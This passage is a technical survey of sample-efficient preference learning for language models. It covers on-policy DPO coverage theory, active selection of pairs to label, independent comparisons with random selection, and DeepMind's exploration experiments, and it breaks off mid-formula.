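In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) allow coverage to change during training. They study a batched form of online DPO in which the current policy generates both responses in every pair. After each batch, developers fit a new policy to that batch alone, and the original model remains the reference policy.

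The policies have the form $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi}$, where $\phi$ lists known features of each response. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much these features vary. If they vary 100 times as much in some direction under the optimal policy as under the sampling policy, the coverage coefficient is at least 100. Let $C(r)$ be the largest coefficient among sampling policies whose parameters lie within distance $r$ of the optimal ones. Then $C(r) \le e^{2r}$.

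If the current policy is within distance $r_k$ of the optimum and the next batch contains $n$ comparisons, then with high probability the next policy is within a distance $r_{k+1}$ given by

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $a$ collects the dependence on dimension, $\beta$ and other quantities. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still. The optimal parameters therefore lie in a sequence of shrinking confidence regions. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

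Suppose, for example, that $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the initial distance is 5, and each batch is just large enough for the first to reduce the distance to 1:

| Batch | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.0069 |

If the reference policy had generated all three batches, the coefficient would have stayed at 22,000 and the final distance would have been 0.58. By the same formula, reaching a distance of 0.0069 would take about 21,000 batches from the reference policy.

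With $R$ as a limit on the size of the parameters, $C = C(R)$, and $\varepsilon$ as the desired distance from the optimal parameters, the general result is

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

The offline bound applies in the worst case to any method that uses only pairs from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues summarize the contrast as $C/\varepsilon^2$ offline against $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on-policy, but they leave out the on-policy bound's $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term for ordinary statistical error, which becomes the larger term at high accuracy. With $R = 10$ and $C$ of a million, reaching $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes 100 million comparisons offline and 4.6 million on-policy. Reaching $\varepsilon = 0.001$ takes a trillion offline and 100 million on-policy.

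Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance, not the shortfall used in most of the other bounds. The shortfall in $J_\beta$ is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2$, so a $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate in distance corresponds to the faster $1/\varepsilon$ rate when $\varepsilon$ denotes the shortfall.

On-policy sampling still needs a large first batch when coverage is poor, because that batch must contain at least about $C$ comparisons. If $C$ is exponential in $1/\beta$, so is the size of the first batch. The theorem is therefore consistent with the lower bound for online DPO, and it explains only why progress is fast after the first informative batch.

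It also suggests how to divide a labelling budget. When coverage improves quickly enough with distance, the first batch should be large, because coverage starts out poor, and the middle batches can be much smaller. The final batch should be large again to provide precision. This schedule removes the logarithmic factor that comes from repeating full-sized batches.

The guarantee assumes the following:

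- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the annotator's preferences are the ones developers want the model to learn.
- The policy class has the form above, with known features, and contains the optimal policy.
- The optimal policy's responses vary in every direction of feature space, with a variance of at least $\lambda$.
- Coverage improves fairly regularly as the policy approaches the optimum. The general bound $C(r) \le e^{2r}$ satisfies this condition.
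- $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which amounts to assuming that rewards have a bounded range.

The variance condition is most restrictive when $\beta$ is small, because the number of comparisons grows like $1/\lambda$. In the earlier two-response example, the reference policy gives the good response 1% of the time. If the only feature indicates whether the response is good, $1/\lambda$ is about 220 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy gives the bad response only once in five million samples, so $1/\lambda$ is about five million. Nearly every pair then contains the good response twice. XPO avoids this problem by drawing one response from the reference policy.

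### Two rounds with a designed sampler

Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen before training, to avoid both the penalty from the first batch and the condition on variance. They call the fixed distribution a preferential G-optimal design, after a classical method of planning experiments that minimizes the largest uncertainty in any prediction.

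A comparison measures only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the design has two steps. For each prompt, it finds the distribution over responses that best limits the uncertainty about any response relative to the average. It then sets how often to use each prompt, because some prompts give more information about the features than others. For the prompt with two responses, the design samples each response half the time, so half of its pairs are informative, compared with 2% of pairs from the reference policy.

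Two rounds are enough. The designed pairs in the first round make the reward estimate reasonably accurate for every response, including those the reference policy almost never writes. The policy based on that estimate has good coverage, so its own pairs in the second round provide the final precision. The structure resembles Zhao and colleagues' two-stage method, with designed pairs making up for the reference policy's poor coverage. For small enough $\varepsilon$ and bounded rewards, each round needs on the order of

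$$n \approx \frac{d\,R^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithms, with neither $C$ nor $\lambda$ in the formula. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the error in each direction in proportion to how much the optimal policy's responses vary in that direction.

For a language model, the difficulty is computing the design. This requires features known in advance, an optimization over the possible responses to each prompt, and a way to produce the responses the design selects. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate problem for every prompt. They report no experiments with the design, so its two-round guarantee is purely theoretical.

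### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested the results about logarithmic regret, greedy sampling and temperature-zero regret only on small synthetic problems, but Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on language models.

The Reddit summarization experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with $\beta = 0.1$, and a larger Pythia reward model to label the pairs. On-policy DPO collected new pairs in each of five rounds, and offline DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model improved substantially across the rounds, while the offline model stopped improving early and declined after its first pass.

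They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with $\beta = 0.05$, again with a reward model as the annotator. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The starting model scored 31.97%.

| Method | Offline, three passes | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26% | 39.83% | 43.16% | 45.44% |
| Preference distillation | 36.45% | 37.89% | 41.38% | 43.99% |

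On-policy DPO scored 4.2 points higher than offline DPO. The two models scored about the same on general benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, so the gain didn't come with a loss of other abilities.

Neither experiment shows that on-policy sampling needs fewer labels. The on-policy models trained on newly labelled pairs in every round, so they used five times as many labels as the offline model on summaries and apparently three times as many on chat. After one round on chat, when both had used roughly the same number of labels, on-policy DPO was 1.4 points behind the offline model, which had trained for three passes. A fairer test would have given the offline method the same number of new labels on responses from the starting model. The results are consistent with the coverage improvement principle, but the extra labels could also explain much of the gain.

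Preference distillation, the other method in the table, trains on the probability that one response beats the other instead of a single choice. A reward model can supply this probability directly. Kim and colleagues prove that removing the randomness of individual choices lets the error fall as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, until it reaches the reward model's own error. The experiment doesn't show this advantage. Distillation trailed on-policy DPO in every round on the length-adjusted measure, though it finished slightly ahead without the adjustment, at 44.1% to 43.5%.

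Some iterative methods measure the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original model. If every round reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so $K$ rounds produce the same policy as a single round with $\beta/K$. In theory, the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring response. REBEL, a distillation method that works this way, rose to 43.8% on AlpacaEval by the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrects for the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.1%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is only 1.2 points.

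## Choosing which prompts and pairs to label

Kim and colleagues' sampler chooses pairs before training. In active learning, an algorithm chooses them during training by scoring many unlabelled pairs and sending annotators only those likely to be most informative. Developers of such methods have reported needing between an eighth and a half as many labels as a passive baseline, mostly in tests with small models and simulated annotators. An independent comparison in 2026 found almost no benefit from one popular method.

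### The uncertainty of a pair

Theorists treat choosing what to label as a dueling bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a learner finds good options by trying them and observing noisy results. In a dueling bandit, the learner sees only which of two options won each trial. Here the options are responses, and the learner also chooses the prompt. If rewards are linear in features $\phi$ with weights $\theta^\star$, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the reward gap between two responses is $\theta^{\star\top}z$, where $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ is their feature difference.

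With $\hat\theta$ as the current estimate, the information matrix and the uncertainty of a pair are

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_s \sigma'(\hat\theta^\top z_s)\, z_s z_s^\top, \qquad u(z) = \|z\|_{H^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Each label adds to $H$ in the direction of its own feature difference, and it adds the most when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps $H$ invertible. The uncertainty $u(z)$ is roughly the standard error of the estimated reward gap. Pessimistic maximum likelihood uses the same kind of norm to penalize policies. An active learner labels the pair with the largest $u(z)$, updates $H$ and repeats.

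Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with two responses described by two features. On 99% of the prompts, the better response's features differ from the worse one's by $z = (1, 0)$. On the other 1%, the difference is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. If the true weights are $(1, \sqrt3)$, the better response's reward is higher by 1 on every prompt, and labelers prefer it 73% of the time.

Of 100 labels on randomly selected prompts, about 99 are on common prompts and one is on an unusual prompt. The standard error of the reward gap is 0.23 for common prompts and 2.3 for unusual ones, so the estimate for unusual prompts is almost uninformative. Choosing the most uncertain pair each time splits the 100 labels evenly and makes both errors 0.32. Random selection would need about 5,000 labels to reach that error on unusual prompts.

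### What random prompts can miss

Developers usually draw prompts uniformly from a pool. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that this can fail badly, with a construction that uses the same two feature differences. Only one of $N$ prompts is unusual, and the better response leads by $\log(N-1)$ on every prompt. With 10,000 prompts the lead is 9.2, so annotators almost never choose the worse response.

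Even so, there is about a 90% chance that 500 random labels all favor the better response and include none for the unusual prompt. The maximum-likelihood fit, restricted to weight vectors no longer than the true one, then uses only the first feature, so it picks the wrong response to the unusual prompt and loses 9.2 there. One label on a common prompt and one on the unusual prompt would almost certainly have been enough for the same fit to recover the true weights exactly. The uncertainty criterion selects the unusual prompt by the second label at the latest.

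How much this matters depends on how one measures the shortfall. Das and colleagues measure it on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, as in $J_\beta$, it is only 0.0009. In the milder example, getting every unusual prompt wrong produces an average shortfall of 0.01. If the pool resembles real use, random selection already allocates labels in proportion to how often each kind of prompt occurs. Choosing prompts actively should therefore help most when rare prompts are disproportionately important, as dangerous requests might be. The construction also requires far more prompts than labels.

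Das and colleagues' algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses the prompt and both responses by the uncertainty criterion. Up to logarithmic factors, its shortfall on the worst prompt after $T$ labels is at most of order

$$S^{3/2}\, d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $S$ limits the length of $\theta^\star$, and $\kappa$ is $1/\sigma'$ at the largest possible reward gap. The number of labels therefore grows like $d^2\kappa/\varepsilon^2$. For a largest gap of 1, $\kappa$ is about 5, and for a gap of 8 it is about 3,000, so the exponential dependence on the reward range remains.

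*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate on the worst prompt. Its algorithm estimates each response's chance of beating a random response. It selects the prompt on which the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best achievable chance differ most, then compares the most promising response with a random one. The proof assumes that the reward and this chance of winning belong to the same class of smooth functions. Das and colleagues object that this assumption generally fails under the Bradley-Terry model when rewards are linear. They also point out that the random response would nearly always lose, so the label would reveal little.

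### Skipping pairs the model is sure of

In some settings prompts arrive one at a time, and the learner can decide only whether to ask for a label. Ji, He and Gu (2024) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. Their theoretical algorithm picks one response at random and the other optimistically, and it requests a label only if the pair's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

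Let $\Delta$ be the smallest reward gap between a best response and any response that isn't best. The threshold is low enough that, whenever the algorithm skips a label, its error is smaller than $\Delta$, so the optimistic response must be a best one even without the label. Every requested label reduces the uncertainty in some direction by at least a fixed amount, which can happen only a limited number of times in $d$ dimensions. The total number of labels is therefore at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$, however many prompts arrive. With 100 features and $\Delta = 0.1$, that is a million labels, ignoring constants. Language models can usually write many responses of nearly equal quality, which makes $\Delta$ tiny and the bound very large. The algorithm also needs to know $\Delta$ in advance.

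The version for language models, ADPO, replaces the matrix norm with the gap between the two responses' implicit DPO rewards. If the gap is below 1.5, meaning the model gives neither response more than an 82% chance of winning, ADPO requests a label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction (a pseudo-label). One formula in the paper reverses the inequality, but the description and the label counts fit this rule. The gap is a much cruder measure than the norm because it doesn't depend directly on which pairs already have labels, so the model can be confident but wrong about a kind of response that no one has compared.

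Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with about 62,000 comparisons, using the existing labels in place of an annotator's. The table gives accuracy on six general benchmarks.

| Method | Labels used | Average of all six | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| DPO, intermediate checkpoint | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
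| DPO, all data | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 | 58.5 | 41.4 | 61.9 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO does better than DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had made almost all its gains by 35,700 labels, so the remaining 26,000 added little on these tests with any method. Selection without pseudo-labels did no better than stopping DPO early. ADPO's advantage was due to the pseudo-labels and came entirely from its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. These benchmarks also measure knowledge and reasoning more than whether people prefer the responses.

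### Measuring uncertainty inside a language model

APO's practical version stays closest to the theory. It takes its features from the fine-tuned language model and computes the uncertainty of every pair in a fixed dataset. Annotators label the most uncertain pairs in each batch, and developers then train a reward model and optimize the policy with PPO. To save computation, this version drops the weights $\sigma'$ from the information matrix, so a one-sided comparison counts as much as an even one.

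Das and colleagues first tested APO with GPT-2 on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the labels. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, chosen by APO, predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. The task was easy, since the reward model only had to learn whether a text is positive.

The other test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a larger reward model as the source of true rewards. With 2,000 labels each, the APO policy beat the random-selection policy 60% of the time. But Das and colleagues built the training set to make careful selection important, raising the share of pairs with a reward gap below 1 from about 43% in the original data to 56%. They note that random selection is more likely to do badly in such a setting.

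Mehta and colleagues measure uncertainty with dropout, running the model several times with different random parts of the network switched off and using the spread of its log-probabilities as an error estimate. They draw the opposing response from the reference policy, because a uniformly random one would be gibberish. They compared this method with uniformly sampled DPO on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator and GPT-4o as the judge. They report gains that can exceed 13%, mostly late in training, but describe the results as somewhat noisy because they could do only a few repeated runs. They don't report how many labels the method saves.

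*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) handles networks whose features change during training by using the gradient of a response's implicit reward as its feature vector. A small change in the model's parameters changes the reward by approximately the gradient times that change, so the reward is nearly linear in the parameters. For very wide, fully connected networks, the paper proves that the error in the reward gap between two responses is at most proportional to the information-matrix norm of the difference in their gradients, plus a small remainder.

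*ActiveDPO*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, makes this affordable in a few steps:

- It computes gradients only for LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters about 1–2% the size of the model.
- It projects each gradient at random onto 8,192 dimensions, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
- It scales every gradient to the same length, so that the length of a response doesn't determine the choice.
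- It updates the matrix after each selected pair, so that one batch doesn't contain many similar pairs.

With only 50 labels per round, most of the 8,192 directions remain untested, so in practice the rule mainly favors pairs unlike those already chosen.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarization and long-form question answering. In each round, they chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs, and a reward model trained on human preferences labelled them. The same reward model generally scored ActiveDPO's responses higher than those from random selection, APO and APL, a heuristic method. The comparison with APO is less informative because APO, unlike the other methods, did not generate new responses as the model improved. Lin and colleagues do not estimate how many labels ActiveDPO saves. They say that selection methods tend to perform alike on noisy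 data and on larger models. In one of their tests, ActiveDPO's lead had disappeared by the last round.

### Thompson sampling with an ensemble

Labeling a pair that the learner is uncertain about may not be useful, for instance if both responses are bad. Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, takes quality into account. The learner keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the data. It draws one function from the posterior and chooses the option that function ranks highest. The draws differ widely while data are scarce, so the learner tries many options, then settles on good ones as data accumulate and the draws agree.

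*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language models in an algorithm called SEA. Computing a posterior over neural reward models is infeasible, so SEA instead uses an ensemble of 20 small networks, or heads, that share one frozen 0.4-billion-parameter model. Each head starts from different random weights, and a penalty keeps its weights near their starting values so that the heads continue to disagree where data are scarce. Searching every possible response is also infeasible, so the policy generates 20 candidates for each prompt. SEA then chooses a head at random and takes the candidate that head scores highest as the first response.

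SEA chooses the second response according to who supplies the labels. If the labels come from users of a live product, SEA uses another random head to pick it, so that both responses are likely to be good. With paid annotators, a bad response does no harm, so SEA picks the one whose chance of beating the first varies most across the heads.

This variance distinguishes uncertainty from a genuine tie. If all the heads estimate the reward gap as 0, they all predict that each response wins half the time. The variance is then zero, so the rule gives no reason to label the pair. If half the heads estimate the gap as 3 and the other half as $-3$, the average gap is still 0, but the predicted winning chances are 95% and 5%, and a label would help determine which response is better. ADPO's rule, applied to the average gap, would treat the two cases alike. The variance is also low when every head predicts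 an easy win for the same response, so SEA avoids one-sided comparisons. Asghari and colleagues also use variance to choose pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with three runs per setting. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied up to 50,000 labels and also judged the results. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many labels as passive online DPO to reach the same win rates, and also needed fewer than XPO and APL.

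Some of this saving comes from extra training that passive DPO lacks, because SEA's ensemble labels about 30% of the training pairs after the first 1,000 samples. When Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing pairs actively helped even without the ensemble's labels, and adding those labels helped further. Active selection also beat passive sampling when both versions trained an ensemble and used it to pick the best of several responses at test time. These results are good evidence that selection itself contributed, at least for a small model with a reward model as its annotator. SEA also did best in a test with GPT-4o-mini as a less predictable annotator.

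### Near-ties, clear wins and mistakes

Researchers do not agree on which pairs are best to label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two pairs are equally uncertain, labeling a pair with equal rewards gives 5.5 times as much information as labeling a pair with a reward gap of 3. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses this reasoning to favor pairs with nearly equal rewards. It proves a bound on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the specific problem, whereas earlier methods based on experimental design mainly provide worst-case guarantees.

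*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two methods that instead favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Papers also differ in how they describe the 2024 work by William Muldrew and colleagues that proposed APL. Lin and colleagues describe APL as favoring pairs with a large estimated reward gap, while *CoAct* (2026) attributes to the same work a rule that selects the pairs whose order the model is least certain of.

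The disagreement arises partly because the labels serve different purposes. Near-ties help estimate a reward function precisely, but choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses does little harm. Pairs that clearly differ in quality may also train a policy faster. When SEA used its heads to pick two likely best answers, the responses shown during training were better, but the final policy improved more slowly than with the variance rule. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to smaller gradients from pairs whose responses are similar in quality. Choosing pairs for uncertainty alone, much as APO does, gave a better final policy than pairing two likely best answers, but a worse one than SEA's rule for paid annotators.

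A third approach looks for the model's mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, published in 2026 in the database journal PVLDB, score a labelled pair by

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

which is high when the model is more likely to write the losing response than the winning one. They call this preference perplexity and use it as a cheap substitute for the size of DPO's gradient. Because they keep the reference policy close to the current one, DPO gives nearly every pair the same weight of one half, and the score doesn't require running the reference model. The substitution is a heuristic, however, since the size of the gradient of a log-ratio doesn't follow from the log-ratio's value. The score also favors pairs with a long winning response, because longer texts have lower total probability.

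The score can't be computed until a pair is labelled, so it can't directly select which pairs to label. Their algorithm, DOTA, groups similar prompts into clusters and treats each cluster as an option in a bandit problem. It repeatedly picks the cluster with the highest average score plus a bonus for clusters it has rarely tried, and generates responses only for prompts sampled from that cluster. On Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models, Zhang and colleagues report that DOTA used a third of the computation needed to train on every prompt, without losing quality across 13 tasks. A reward model supplies the labels, so the savings are in generation and training time, not in human judgements.

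### Independent comparisons with random selection

The methods' own developers reported all the savings so far. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested APL against random selection without proposing a new method. Its version of APL first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap from those prompts. Both methods chose from responses written by the current policy and used the same number of labels.

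The models were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The annotators ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to models in the GPT-5 family. APL had no consistent advantage in win rate with any annotator, and it made each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model take about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the annotator on the harmlessness task, APL preserved general abilities better on every model tested, but random selection won more comparisons.

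APL's clearest benefit was stability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with random selection, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 points with one annotator and 12 with another. With APL, it barely changed. The standard deviations under random selection were 16 and 14 points, larger than the average losses, because only some runs collapsed. The effect was much smaller on Qwen and Llama. Policies with high win rates could also suffer such losses. With DeBERTa as both annotator and judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons but lost more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

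Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their tests, APL needed clearly fewer labels than passive online DPO at 1 billion parameters, but almost the same number at 6.9 billion. With GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, the model trained with APL improved quickly at first and then fell behind. Lin and colleagues also found APL worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B.

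Three groups found that APL's advantage was absent or unreliable, so the case against it is fairly strong, but the case against active selection in general is much weaker. Oh and colleagues tested only APL, on models of at most 7 billion parameters. APL does not track which directions in feature space the labels have covered, and it favors large reward gaps, which has little theoretical justification when the estimates are already accurate. SEA's variance rule and ActiveDPO's gradients, which Oh and colleagues did not test, address these weaknesses.

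## Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment: a reported tenfold saving in labels

A method with a selection rule much like SEA's produced a larger saving than any of these. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their model reached a given win rate with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, while ordinary offline training needed more than 200,000. The measured tenfold saving is fairly convincing for the setting they tested. They also projected that the saving would grow to a thousandfold at a million comparisons, but this depends on the shapes of two fitted curves.

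### A forerunner with a fixed language model

Three of the same researchers had already tried the idea on a system in which only the reward model learned. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to write 100 responses to each prompt, and never updated it. Their reward model scored the responses, and the one with the highest score became the system's answer. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels and also judged the answers against ordinary Gemini Nano responses. The researchers compared four ways of choosing two of the 100 responses to label:

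- Passive sampling takes two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favors responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose outcome an ensemble of reward models disagrees about most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two members of the ensemble at random and takes each one's favorite.

Double Thompson sampling had the best average performance over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match passive sampling with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that did not use uncertainty estimates, but it performed much worse than double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on and then dropped far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept using labels on responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

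The simulated labels were realistically noisy. When asked the same question twice, the annotator gave the same answer 62% of the time on average, about the rate expected if it typically picked the better response 75% of the time.

All the performance curves leveled off before the end of the experiment. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reward model, a small network on top of a frozen language model. They still speculate that the saving might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels.

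### Four ways to spend the same labels

In the 2026 experiment, Asghari and colleagues also trained the language model, starting from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to human choices supplied the preference labels. They trained on 200,000 prompts in batches of 64 and measured the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts. Both model families date from 2024.

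| Algorithm | Model that writes the compared responses | When the policy changes | Does uncertainty guide the choice of pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | No |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | Every 25,600 labels | No |
| Online | Current policy | Every 64 labels | No |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Every 64 labels | Yes |

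All four use a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried to train online without one and could not make it work.

### What happens in one update

After each batch of 64 labels, the online algorithms update the reward model. The policy then takes one gradient step on the same batch, using the updated reward model, and another on unlabelled responses to 64 new prompts. The reward model ranks the sixteen responses to each prompt, and the algorithm pairs the best with the worst and the second-best with the second-worst, using each pair in both orders.

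The policy learns by a variant of REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. In simplified form, a sampled response $y$ contributes the gradient

$$\big(s + c\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $s$ is a signal from the reward model and $c$ is a small positive constant. A positive total raises the probability of the response and a negative total lowers it. Asghari and colleagues call the constant an affirmative nudge. They added it because performance in online training often improves for a while and then collapses, and they regard it as essential to their gains from online learning.

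The constant may work for the same reason as the fine-tuning term in RPO. Suppose the better response in a pair gets a signal of 0.4 and the worse one $-0.4$. Without the constant, the update depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so both probabilities can fall, as in DPO. With $c = 0.05$, the signals become 0.45 and $-0.35$, so the update also pushes slightly toward both responses.

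This explanation is incomplete. In plain REINFORCE, the constant would make no difference on average, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has mean zero when responses are sampled from the policy. This algorithm picks responses with extreme scores, so the mean may not be zero, and clipping the gradients can also change the result. Asghari and colleagues support the constant with experiments, not a theorem.

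### How the ensemble chooses a pair

The researchers measure uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input called an epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a different reward function that might explain the labels. Index 0 gives the ordinary estimate, which they use to train the policy, and indices 1 to 100 give the members of an ensemble.

Each member combines two small networks that take as input the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on the labels. Where labels are scarce, the random networks keep the members' predictions different, as the penalty on SEA's heads does. Where there are more labels, the trained networks correct for the random ones. The added networks amount to less than 5% of the model's parameters, and training them doesn't change the main network.

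Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the algorithm uses each of the 100 members to estimate the first response's chance of winning, then requests a label for the pair whose 100 estimates have the largest variance. This is the infomax rule from 2024. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

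The experiment returns to a rule that had lost to double Thompson sampling. The rule probably performs better here because the policy now improves. When the language model is fixed, poor responses keep appearing among the 100 candidates, and the rule can keep selecting them for comparison. As the policy improves, it produces fewer poor responses.

Separating the reward model from the policy probably helps as well. *ActiveUltraFeedback* includes a test of a similar rule, also with an ensemble, on an 8-billion-parameter model, using pairs selected from the responses of 30 language models. A reward model trained on the selected pairs gained 0.297 on a benchmark, about the same as the 0.278 gained with random pairs. A policy trained directly on the selected pairs with DPO did clearly worse than one trained on random pairs, with an average gain of 0.016 on four benchmarks against 0.046. Pairs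 with a large predicted gap in quality gave the policy gains of 0.120 to 0.127.

Asghari and colleagues' algorithm sends uncertain pairs to the annotator and uses the labels to improve the reward model. It then trains the policy on pairs whose responses the reward model scores far apart. An algorithm without a reward model would have to use the same labelled pairs both to learn about preferences and to train the policy.

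### How much of the saving comes from exploration

The tenfold saving is the product of a factor from online updating and a factor from exploration. If online training without exploration had needed 60,000 labels to reach the same win rate, online updating would account for a factor of 3.3 and exploration for a factor of 3. Asghari and colleagues describe both factors as enormous. They plot each algorithm's win rate but quantify only the combined saving. Periodic and plain online training did much better than offline training, but *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the paper, notes that neither matched online training with exploration.

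The headline comparison, at 20,000 labels, puts periodic training at a disadvantage because its first new policy comes only after 25,600. Until then it collects responses from the starting model, as offline training does. A schedule with shorter periods might have captured some of the gain from online updating by 20,000 labels.

The 2024 experiment isolates the effect of exploration because the language model never changed. Its best exploration rule also reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten. But that system chose the best of 100 responses instead of training a policy, and its best rule differed from the one in the 2026 experiment, so the saving may not carry over.

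*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) provides some evidence on what exploration adds to online training. Its algorithm resembles SEA but also chooses which prompts to have labelled, an extension Asghari and colleagues had suggested. Each member of an ensemble votes for the best of twenty responses. If the votes are widely split, the prompt goes to the annotator. Otherwise the policy trains on the ensemble's judgement. The table gives final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of annotator labels in parentheses.

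| Model | Passive online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.85% (64,000) | 14.23% (45,300) | 15.32% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.81% (64,000) | 11.54% (45,300) | 11.71% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.47% (38,400) | 44.36% (27,300) | 44.39% (18,300) |

AERO finished ahead of passive online DPO in every case with less than half the labels. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it had matched DPO's best score by 6,600 labels, compared with 38,400 for DPO, a saving of nearly sixfold. By the same measure, the saving was about ninefold on Qwen and twofold on the smallest Llama.

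These ratios are rough because they come from three checkpoints per run, mostly from single runs, and because DPO's scores rose so little with extra labels that a small scoring error changes the ratio a lot. The savings also include the benefit of training on the ensemble's labels, as do those for SEA and for Asghari and colleagues' method. In a separate test on the smallest model, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the annotator but chose them at random. Averaged over three runs, AERO had a higher win rate than random selection at every number of labels compared, so its choice of prompts contributed something by itself.

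Exploration therefore seems able to reduce the labels online training needs by a factor of at least two, and perhaps much more. Online updating contributes a similar factor, so a tenfold total saving over offline training is plausible.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rates of offline training and of their exploration algorithm with curves of the form

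$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

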